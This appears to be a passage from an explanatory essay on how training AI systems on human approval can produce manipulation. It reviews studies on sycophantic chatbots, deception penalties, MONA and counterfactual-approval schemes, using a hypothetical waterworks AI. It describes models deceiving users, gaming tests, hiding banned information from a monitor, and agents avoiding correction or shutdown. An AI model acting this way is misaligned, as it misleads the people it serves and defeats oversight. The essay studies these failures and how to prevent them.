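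The episode is useful evidence because nobody designed it to go wrong, but it is weak evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and describes its explanation only as an "early assessment". It is also debatable how much of the model's behavior was manipulation. Telling a user that a bad business plan is brilliant deceives them, unless they recognize the praise as flattery.

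### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tested the most natural safeguard by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, at up to 75% of the data. The harmful behaviour barely declined. The chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did improve, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked. The tests were of little use even without the safety examples, since the trained chatbot scored the same as the original when only 2% of users were gullible.

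Williams and colleagues also had a second, stronger model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried training the chatbot against the rejected conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually have discovered the lie, but they might never discover that the same incentive led the chatbot to raise doubts about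 the weather.

Wen and colleagues tested a deception detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people. A detector that catches planted deception may therefore miss deception that arises unintentionally in training.

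### Penalising deception directly

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had more success with a penalty for misleading the listener. In their main example, one language model tries to persuade another to come and view a house. The seller knows the true features of the house, and the buyer doesn't. Let *φ* be the list of true features, each recorded as 0 or 1, and *b* the buyer's beliefs about them. If the seller speaks *n* times, the measure is

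*misalignment = (1/n)(|φ − b_end| − |φ − b_start|)*

where |·| adds up the differences over all features. The measure rises if the buyer ends up further from the truth, even if each statement by the seller was technically accurate. It matched human ratings of deceptiveness better than four older measures did.

Abdulhai and colleagues first used the measure to compare language models before and after instruction tuning, the further training (including RLHF or similar methods) that turns a plain model into an assistant. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the listener was more misled.

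| Task | Llama 8B, plain → tuned | Llama 70B, plain → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a house viewing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Asking for a donation | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

Tuning reduced deception in five of the eight comparisons and increased it in two, both in house selling, where the seller can gain by misleading the buyer. The paper's text describes bargaining as another task in which tuned models often deceive more, but these two pairs of models don't show it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of approval, because tuning changes a lot about a model, including its general skill at conversation, and nobody had rated these models on selling houses.

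The researchers then trained the smaller plain model with a reward for leaving the buyer's beliefs close to the truth. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, 77.6% below that of the ready-made tuned version. Its task success score was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the tuned version. The researchers did not consider this a significant sacrifice, and scores vary widely between conversations, but the difference might matter to a seller.

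So training can discourage deception as well as encourage it. But applying this penalty requires a complete list of the facts. Abdulhai and colleagues had one because they had invented the house. In the town, somebody would first have to find out that the AI had drained the wetland, and if the town already knew, the AI would gain nothing by hiding it.

### Manipulation on request

The largest recent experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, investments or health supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to persuade them of a particular view. The instruction also required manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt,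 with some of these people and prohibited deception with the rest.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was told to use such techniques, and 8.8% did when it was given only the hidden goal. These figures are approximate because a language model labeled the replies. Its labels matched experts' on about 95% of clear cases, but matched human checkers' on only 57% of cases chosen to be difficult.

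The manipulative techniques added surprisingly little. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change people's minds, though those that disparaged outsiders or sowed doubt were more likely to. The effects were strongest for investments and weakest for supplements. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure a system's influence.

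Akbulut and colleagues wrote the model's goal into its instruction, which is an important limitation for this question. Their results show that a current model can change people's opinions and sometimes uses manipulative techniques to do so without being told to, but no score depended on those people's approval.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) comes closer to testing incentives. The researchers tested six leading models in 13,590 runs of six tasks, varying what the model stood to gain, whether its instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, and how much manipulation would help. The models dealt mostly with other models or with scripted characters. In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so an agent can get more by exaggerating. In some runs the researchers penalized exaggeration. The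 penalty had a bigger effect on lying than anything else they varied, although it had almost no effect on one of the six models, Llama.

In the sales task, a seller answers five factual questions about a product. Product quality had the most effect on how much models misled buyers, and they did so more when an honest answer would have lost the sale. The size of the reward made little difference. A model's behaviour in one task also barely predicted its behaviour in another. When Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated, the rankings for different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.055. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. With six models, a single correlation could easily be due to chance, but the average of ten is more reliable. It suggests that the town would learn little about how the waterworks AI answers questions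 on water quality by testing it on, say, negotiation.

These incentives, too, existed only in the scenario. A model that responds to a penalty described in its instructions is doing something different from a model trained with that penalty.

Models in such scenarios may also manipulate because they are being sycophantic towards the researchers. A scenario with a secret goal, a rich reward for dishonesty and a note that manipulation is acceptable strongly hints at what its author expects to see, and a model that has learned to please whoever writes its instructions might play along. This fits Zaman and colleagues' finding that, in the sales task, all six models complied when their instructions prohibited manipulation. If so, the scenarios exaggerate how often models would manipulate people unprompted. This isn't entirely reassuring, because a model that changes its behaviour to please its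 testers is still seeking approval. Sycophancy towards researchers also doesn't explain the results of Wen and colleagues, whose models had no hint that anyone wanted them to defend wrong answers.

### Lasting changes in what people value

None of this work shows that a system trained on approval permanently changed real people's standards. Wen and colleagues measured mistaken beliefs about the answers. In the study by Williams and colleagues, most of the users the chatbots harmed already wanted the wrong thing, and the chatbots went along with it. Akbulut and colleagues asked people about policies and supplements, which involves values, but they asked immediately after the conversation. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 60 on a scale may return to 40 within days, and may have learned a new fact without changing any value.

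The closest case in training is the setting where simulated users wondered whether to try something harmful. The researchers made users who went ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, and the chatbot learned to encourage users to go ahead. As in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, an early action made later ratings more generous. But the researchers built this change into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that training will exploit such a change where it exists, and doesn't measure how often it exists.

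Time is a large part of the difficulty, because a campaign like the one in the town takes years to work, whereas the conversations in this experiment lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond what the short conversations had produced. So their methods in 2024 weren't good enough to train a model to respond to the stronger incentive that a longer horizon creates. An experiment with real people would also have to make lasting changes to what they care about, which few ethics boards would allow.

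There is even less evidence on systems choosing who evaluates them. The chatbot that singled out 2% of users could tell its evaluators apart, but the researchers chose them, as they did in all the training experiments covered here.

### Does the AI have to want approval?

Some researchers think the argument from incentives rests on a mistake. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A robot rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred the reward signal to the pizza. Turner argues that training on a reward needn't produce such an agent. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network so that some behaviour becomes more likely. Writing later as TurnTrout, he suggests replacing "reward" with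 "cognition-updater", and complains that prominent thinkers had treated reward-seeking as if it followed from the definition of reinforcement learning.

In the town example, the objection is that penalizing the AI for disapproval doesn't in itself make it want to avoid disapproval. It might just come to like repairing pipes. This seems right as a point about definitions, and it is a good reason not to infer an AI's motives from the formula used to score it.

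But manipulation can spread through training without any motive. Suppose residents ask the AI about the wetland, and it gives either a frank answer, which 20% of them approve of, or a vague one, which 90% approve of. At first, only 1% of its answers are vague. In each round of training, the designers keep the answers that residents approved of and train the AI to imitate them. This multiplies the odds of a vague answer by 90/20, or 4.5, each round. The share of vague answers rises to about 4% after one round, 48% after three, and 95% after five.

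The AI doesn't have to know that residents are rating it. The same arithmetic would apply if the AI graded its own answers and was a little too generous to the vague ones, and then there would be no resident to fool. Selection produces a moth that looks like bark in roughly the same way, without the moth knowing anything about birds.

An incentive affects behaviour only if the AI produces that behaviour at least occasionally. If the AI never gave a vague answer to begin with, training would have nothing to multiply, and the share of vague answers would stay at zero however much residents liked them. But even rare behaviour can spread quickly. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot had been through safety training and almost never misbehaved at the start. New behaviour arose only through random variation in its replies, yet the chatbot learned to manipulate within a few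 rounds of training.

Turner limits his claim to certain training methods, including PPO, the algorithm that Wen and colleagues used. The scope of the claim is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online forum question, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the real target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute.

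The experiments on approval don't settle the question either. Williams and colleagues let their chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and seldom mentioned any other goal. That looks more like a habit the model rationalizes than a plan to get thumbs-ups, but such written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's replies. Neither they nor Wen and colleagues gave a model the choice in Turner's definition, between approval without success and success without approval.

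The answer would make a practical difference. Suppose the town hires an ecologist to publish monthly photographs of the wetland. An AI that had only picked up a habit of vagueness would keep giving vague answers, and the photographs would now let residents see that they were evasive, whereas an AI that wanted the residents' approval would start considering how to influence the ecologist.

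## What if the AI is scored by what people approve of now?

An AI that tried to influence the ecologist would be basing its plan on future verdicts. One remedy is to leave those verdicts out of the score. Under *current-time approval*, designers judge every plan by the standards people hold before the AI acts, so the AI can't raise its score by changing people's standards afterward.

### Why a plan to change the judge scores badly

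In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) distinguishes an easy problem of *wireheading* from a hard one. Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with whatever provides it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of rats that forgot to eat and sleep when they could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre.

The easy problem concerns an agent that predicts the reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the highest prediction. If the agent can edit the program that calculates its reward, it will predict a very high reward for making the program output an enormous number. The solution is to use the current program to score each plan's predicted outcome. If the current program rewards diamonds, it gives no reward to a future with an edited program and no diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this approach *current-RF optimisation* (RF stands for reward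 function) and trace it to a 2007 proposal by Schmidhuber for agents that can rewrite their own code.

In the notation used for Bob and Diana, real-time reward rates each step by *R_θₜ*. A current-RF agent choosing an action at step *k* instead maximises, over the coming steps,

*Σ R_θₖ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*

Each later step is rated by the standards people hold when the AI makes its choice, *θₖ*, instead of the standards they hold at that step, *θₜ*. Changing people's later standards therefore no longer changes any rating.

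The problem is hard when the score depends on people, because designers have to define how much people like a plan, and the agent can usually influence whatever they choose to measure. If the score counts residents' objections, the AI gains by talking residents out of objecting, even if nobody can tamper with the program that counts them. Approval-directed agents, like Christiano's Arthur, avoid this by choosing each action based on whether people approve of that action, without planning ahead to raise people's approval overall.

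In the town, the AI might consider plan 3, the advertising campaign followed by the drainage. If it scores the plan by the verdicts it predicts residents will give afterwards, 20% object and the plan scores 11. By today's standards, 85% object and the score falls to −2. Using today's standards lowers the plan's score without anyone having to write a rule against campaigns or work out beforehand which kinds of advertising to prohibit.

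| Plan | Score by residents' later standards | Score by today's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Careful plan | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Open drainage | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Campaign | 11 | −2 |
| 4. Out of sight | 13 | 13 |
| 5. Ask only those who gain | 12 | 12 |
| 6. Water meters | 4 | 4 |

The AI still drains the wetland, because plan 4 still has the highest score. In the formula for *d*, current-time approval holds people's standards *sᵢ* fixed but lets the AI affect their beliefs *bᵢ* and the group *G*. Plans 4 and 5 would also fail if the AI had to show the whole town its complete plan, but that would be a separate requirement about what residents know and who gets a vote.

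### Standards fixed once

"Now" could mean the day the AI starts work. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, who introduced the DR-MDP, call the resulting objective *initial reward*:

*U = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*, summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

It protects Bob, whose original standards favour being left alone at every step, over any horizon.

But Diana's figures are the same as Bob's, so an AI trainer that maximises initial reward never nudges her to exercise, even though she would soon be glad of it. This is *lock-in*, which means holding an agent, or the people it serves, to standards they would otherwise have outgrown.

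A therapy chatbot could do more harm in this way, because people often go to therapy to change what they want. Suppose a client arrives convinced that he deserves to be alone, and dislikes any conversation that questions this. A chatbot that maximises his initial ratings has no incentive to question that belief. Even if he recovers, it will keep choosing responses that he would have rated highly when he first arrived.

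A town's values change too, though more slowly. Many people in 1950 thought of wetlands as wasteland, and an AI scored by their standards would drain this one with hardly any penalty.

Fixed standards also give the AI a new reason to influence people. Suppose residents can vote to switch the AI off, and will probably do so if they come to disagree with its standards. Being switched off is a bad outcome by those standards, because the next system would do things differently. The AI can therefore gain by preventing residents from changing their minds, which may give it an incentive to campaign for the old values, though not for new ones.

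### Standards refreshed at every step

Designers could avoid stale standards by surveying the town each year and scoring that year's plans by the standards people hold then. Whether this reintroduces manipulation depends on how the AI treats future surveys.

If the AI adds up the scores it expects from all future surveys, this is the same as real-time reward, and the campaign still gives it a higher total score from the seventh year on.

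The AI could instead judge the entire future by this year's standards. It then gains nothing from easier standards next year, but it may still have an incentive to preserve this year's, because next year's standards will determine what it does next year. Everitt and colleagues show this with the grid of rocks and diamonds. An agent that anticipates how the user's correction would change its later actions walks around the user, keeps its mistaken reward for rocks, and gathers them, because this scores highest under its current reward function.

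Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that evaluates the future by today's reward function and plans as though that function will always guide it. This agent gains nothing by avoiding the user or tampering with the reward function. It passes the user, receives the correction, and gathers diamonds. So an agent can plan many steps ahead without an incentive to control its future reward function, if it ignores how that function will change.

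The first drawback is waste. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose reward function changes may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds. The town's AI might likewise sell land this year that residents will want back next year, even if every poll shows that opinion is changing.

The other drawback matters more in the town. The result holds only if the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects nothing except the agent's own choices. This is plausible for a program on a computer but false for people, because they act on their standards too. A campaign that made residents proud of taking short showers would cut the cost of the water supply, and an AI judged by today's standards could gain from the campaign if few residents objected. Such a campaign may be harmless, but the AI still has a reason to change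 what people value.

### Making the agent short-sighted

A more direct solution is to make the agent indifferent to anything after the current step. On its own this would be a poor way to run a waterworks, since the AI would never invest in anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that a far-sighted overseer should make up for the short-sighted agent. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The score for a step is

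*r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ*

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at step ten also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it, which is how an agent can learn to set up a trick at step one and profit from it later. MONA reinforces each action only for the score of its own step.

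Suppose that relining all the town's mains would score 3 this year, while the streets are dug up, and 14 in every later year. An AI that looked only one year ahead would choose the careful plan for its 9 points, although relining would have the higher total by the third year. Under MONA, an engineer who understood the later savings might add 10 points to this year's score for relining, and the AI would then reline the mains. The campaign scores −1 this year, so it would need a bonus of more than 10 points to beat the careful plan, and an engineer who judged by today's standards would give it none.

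Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for the current step, for example by making a person wrongly believe that the step will turn out well.

They then compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same reward for each step in both methods. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini was already so good at such problems that the researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and then programs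 that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests it never saw.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model with ordinary training learned to encode the nationality in the summary without mentioning it, apparently by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Changing only the applicant's nationality changed this model's decisions but not those of the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

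The third environment was a grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data Farquhar and colleagues released for one version of this game. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time, whereas with MONA it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The original experiments also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but when the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

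These are good results for a training change that gives the overseer no extra information, but it is less clear why the programming model behaved. The podcast host Daniel Filan raised an objection in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. If the rater checks only whether tests are correct, trivial tests score as well as thorough ones, so MONA gives the model no reason to prefer thorough tests. Lindner replied that the rating model probably had a slight bias towards thorough tests despite its instructions, as a human rater would. This seems reasonable, but it means that MONA relied on the overseer rating the first step of the trick at least slightly below honest work.

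MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. The programming model still sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that RLHF, as people usually practise it, is already close to MONA because it optimises one response at a time. Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead people within a single answer, so MONA would not have helped. It is mainly useful against plans like the campaign, which loses points at first and gains more years later.

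Designers can shorten the steps to leave less room for tricks, but then the overseer has more steps to judge and the agent has less freedom. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For the waterworks, a year is probably too long, since the AI could drain the wetland in a month.

### Where the foresight comes from

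MONA's protection can fail if the overseer's estimate depends too heavily on what actually happens. Suppose the town's engineer just forecasts the AI's future scores, without considering whether the campaign is a good idea. Once the campaign has worked, it earns 2 points a year more than the careful plan. A ten-year forecast would add 20 points to the campaign's score for this year, and the campaign would beat the careful plan by 19 to 9. The AI would still consider only this year's score, but the engineer's forecast would reward it for the campaign's later gains.

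Farquhar and colleagues observed this in the loan environment. They let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used the resulting reward as approval, instead of asking an overseer to judge the summary. The agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, the frozen model detected it, and the cheating returned. A prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning why.

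Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of constructing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out anything they couldn't do. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often judge how useful a step is without seeing what the agent does next, as in their main experiments. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer waits for the real outcome and passes the reward back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

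Filan points out that an overseer's knowledge can be dangerous if it is incomplete. Overseers may reward the first step of a trick because they correctly foresee a good result but miss the bad way in which the AI gets it. Overseers who don't foresee the result have no reason to reward that step, and those who foresee both the result and the method will reject it. Lindner thinks the dangerous combination is less likely than the other two. That may be true of a person thinking a plan through, but a consultant who forecasts approval ratings for a living could easily foresee the result and miss the method.

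Heath began to measure how well MONA works when a learned model replaces the grid's perfect overseer. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval score. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

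This is very weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails at cheating. His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat, and the results give little basis for predicting which.

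### Plans the overseer can't judge

Even a perfectly honest overseer limits what the AI can learn. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. They don't recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose failures people could mostly still notice and fix. They also prove a lower bound on its performance. If training works perfectly and *rᴬ* is the value an expert could obtain by taking over after the agent's step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

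Their example of what might be lost is "Move 37", from the second game that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder but later considered it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is the best example, because Lee thought hard about the move and commentators partly understood it. He thinks some of the opening moves that computers have discovered are better examples, because people see their point only after playing out about ten further moves.

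This suggests that the loss depends on how long overseers can spend on each move. Lindner argues that people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have invented, and says he finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write. Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and seeing how far the program surpasses its overseer. This would be informative because Go has a clear winner, which makes success easier to measure than it is for a town.

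The water meters stay at 4 points for a related reason. Current-time approval treats residents' dislike of the meters as final, whether it is a settled objection or comes from never having lived with a meter.

### A stand-in for the judge

An AI may consider thousands of plans in a morning, too many for a town's residents to vote on each one, so in practice a learned model has to imitate their verdicts. According to Demski, the main problems with approval-directed agents are whether people can trust this model and whether such agents can compete with ones that plan ahead freely.

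The model can learn the wrong thing even from perfect data. Demski imagines teaching an AI what it means to build a bridge by showing it examples that people have labelled. The AI could conclude, as intended, that these are bridges. It could also conclude that these are the things people labelled as bridges for this training set, which always fits the labels at least as well. More examples don't help, because any new label fits the second hypothesis too. In the town, a model trained on survey results might learn what residents care about, or it might learn what gets a tick on the form, which an AI could exploit.

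Demski suggests asking people about hypothetical cases, including worlds where nobody is there to label anything. For instance, a resident could say whether draining a wetland would be bad in a town that holds no surveys. But people would need to understand how the AI represents the world to correct its hypotheses this way, and Demski considers explaining that to them a large problem in itself.

Human pride gives some reason to hope that a planning mind can judge its plans using a stand-in for the person whose approval it wants. A woman might be proud of her honesty largely because her grandmother, whom she admires, can't stand liars. She would love to hear her grandmother praise her for it, and she could probably earn that praise with a well-made lie. But she feels ashamed as soon as she thinks of lying, because she imagines her grandmother disapproving of the plan itself. She may reject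 the lie even when she is certain that nobody would find out.

So a capable planner can want someone's approval and still reject plans to get it by deceit. This is encouraging because it suggests that current-time approval doesn't require a short-sighted agent. But it doesn't show how to build a planner like this, and both of Demski's practical problems remain open. The woman may be wrong about what her grandmother would say, particularly on subjects her grandmother never discussed. And if the woman works as a chemist, her grandmother, real or imagined, can't tell her whether her next experiment is a good idea.

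## What if it is scored by what people would have approved of without its influence?

Current-time approval leaves the water meters at 4 points even if residents are about to change their minds for their own reasons. *Counterfactual approval* rates each plan by the standards people would have held if the AI had not influenced them, so it counts changes of mind that would have happened anyway without rewarding the AI for causing others.

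To apply it, designers need a *baseline*, an imagined course of events without the AI's influence. Let *s̄ᵢ* be the standards that person *i* would hold under the baseline by the time the plan takes effect. The share who disapprove becomes

*d = (1/n) Σ D(s̄ᵢ, bᵢ)*, summed over everyone in *G*

Beliefs stay as they really are, because in a world without the AI there would be no plan for residents to have beliefs about.

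Suppose a coming drought will make residents care more about wasted water, and will cut opposition to meters from 70% to 40% whatever the AI does. Alternatively, suppose there is no drought, but the AI could bring about the same change with a campaign that costs it one point. The meters then score as follows:

| What cuts the opposition | By residents' later standards | By today's standards | By counterfactual standards |
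|---|---|---|---|
| A drought | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| The AI's campaign | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Only the counterfactual score treats the drought and the campaign differently. A yearly survey of current standards would pick up the drought's effect a year late, and the campaign's effect too.

Plans 3, 4 and 5 score the same as under current-time approval (−2, 13 and 12), so the AI still drains the wetland out of sight. With the drought, the meter plan overtakes the careful plan, 10 points to 9, but this affects the AI's choice only if something else rules out plans 4 and 5.

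### Learning a goal without steering it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect its goal. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can put in something easy. If its goal is whatever the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still put in its own message, but that doesn't affect the goal.

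In the formal version, an agent acts and observes until it has a complete history *h*. A learning process then gives *P(R | h)*, the probability that *R* is the right reward function given *h*. The agent tries to get high reward according to what it ends up learning.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it will learn on average. That is, the expected reward function

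*Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R*, summed over histories and reward functions

is the same for every policy *π* (a rule for choosing actions), and this stays true from any point in the history onward. The paper's example of a riggable process is a child who takes career advice from whichever parent they ask. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they ask their mother. They would do so even if asking her cost a point under both reward functions, because 9 is still more than 1. The campaign in plan 3 is rigging of this kind.

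An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the average doesn't change. But the agent will swap them, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

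The stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, excludes this trick. It requires that

*P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)*, summed over possible environments *μ*

In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the environment determine which reward function is right, and the agent's actions can only help it learn those facts. The process in the chess game is influenceable, because the swap changes which reward follows from the same toss. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect honest evidence to shift its opinion in a direction it chooses.

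Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. The agent can't change an uninfluenceable goal, but it may still be a goal that nobody wanted, since the best behaviour can include losing at chess on purpose.

The researchers tested the career example on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They defined the correct career as the one the mother would name, and the counterfactual agent used that definition. The standard agent treated both careers as equally likely until it asked a parent, then went by the answer of whichever parent it asked first.

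| What the agent knows beforehand | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks over to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing it changes its reward. In the second row, it avoids both parents and takes the money. An AI that could predict unfavorable survey results would have the same reason to keep delaying the survey. The counterfactual agent's lead in the third row is partly a result of the experiment's setup, because the researchers had decided that the mother was right, and the standard agent asks the father, who is nearer.

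Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This protection therefore requires designers to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Withholding credit for changed standards

The envelope is a thought experiment, and a working AI needs a score it can calculate. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary parts and *delicate* ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, as with people's political beliefs. The method uses causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used these diagrams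 to identify what an agent could have an incentive to control.

To score an action, the designers leave out every effect it has through the delicate part. They calculate how that part would have developed after some default action and use the result in the score. Everything else in the score still depends on the action being scored. For plan 3, the score uses the drainage's real saving, but the objections are those residents would raise if they had never seen the campaign.

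In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It therefore has no incentive to push anyone into the river or to pull anyone out.

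The other test used the simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. When Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate, those tastes still drifted, but more slowly and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Because a system can influence people without having an incentive to, Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, that the delicate part be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They concede that stability is hard to prove. The town's AI might wear down residents' interest in the wetland without ever campaigning against it, by sending bills that mention only savings.

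Carroll and colleagues define a version for the DR-MDP, called *natural shifts reward*:

*U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*

Here *π_noop* is a policy of doing nothing. At each step, the formula takes every state *θ* that the person might have been in by then if the AI had done nothing. It averages the ratings the person would give the AI's actual action in those states, weighted by how likely each state was. This avoids lock-in where people would have changed on their own.

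This scoring method helps Diana no more than initial reward did, because without the AI's influence she would stay on the couch and dislike every nudge to exercise. Since *θ* includes beliefs as well as values, an AI teacher also earns nothing for the higher ratings that come from improving how someone thinks, even when it corrects a plain mistake. The formula for *d* above can credit the AI for changing beliefs, so it would reward telling residents that meters lower most bills, but it would also allow plan 4.

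Natural shifts reward can also give an AI a reason to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but never pursues it. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. Without the AI's influence, he would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the AI gets a high score for making him one and keeping him one, however miserable he becomes.

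### Rating an action the AI did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes another approach, which doesn't require predicting what people would have wanted. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to make the rated action more or less likely.

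Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. If the supervisor rates the action the agent took, tampering gets 10 and honesty gets 1. Suppose instead that the agent asks the supervisor to rate a separately chosen action, and that it tampers half the time. The honest action then gets 6 on average and the tampering action gets 5, so honesty still rates one point higher, because the bonus is equally likely to be added to either rating.

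The general guarantee follows the same reasoning. Let *δ(k)* be the true approval of the action *k* that the agent asks about, *c* the distortion caused by the action it takes, and *π(k)* the probability of choosing *k*. The average training update is

*E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)]*

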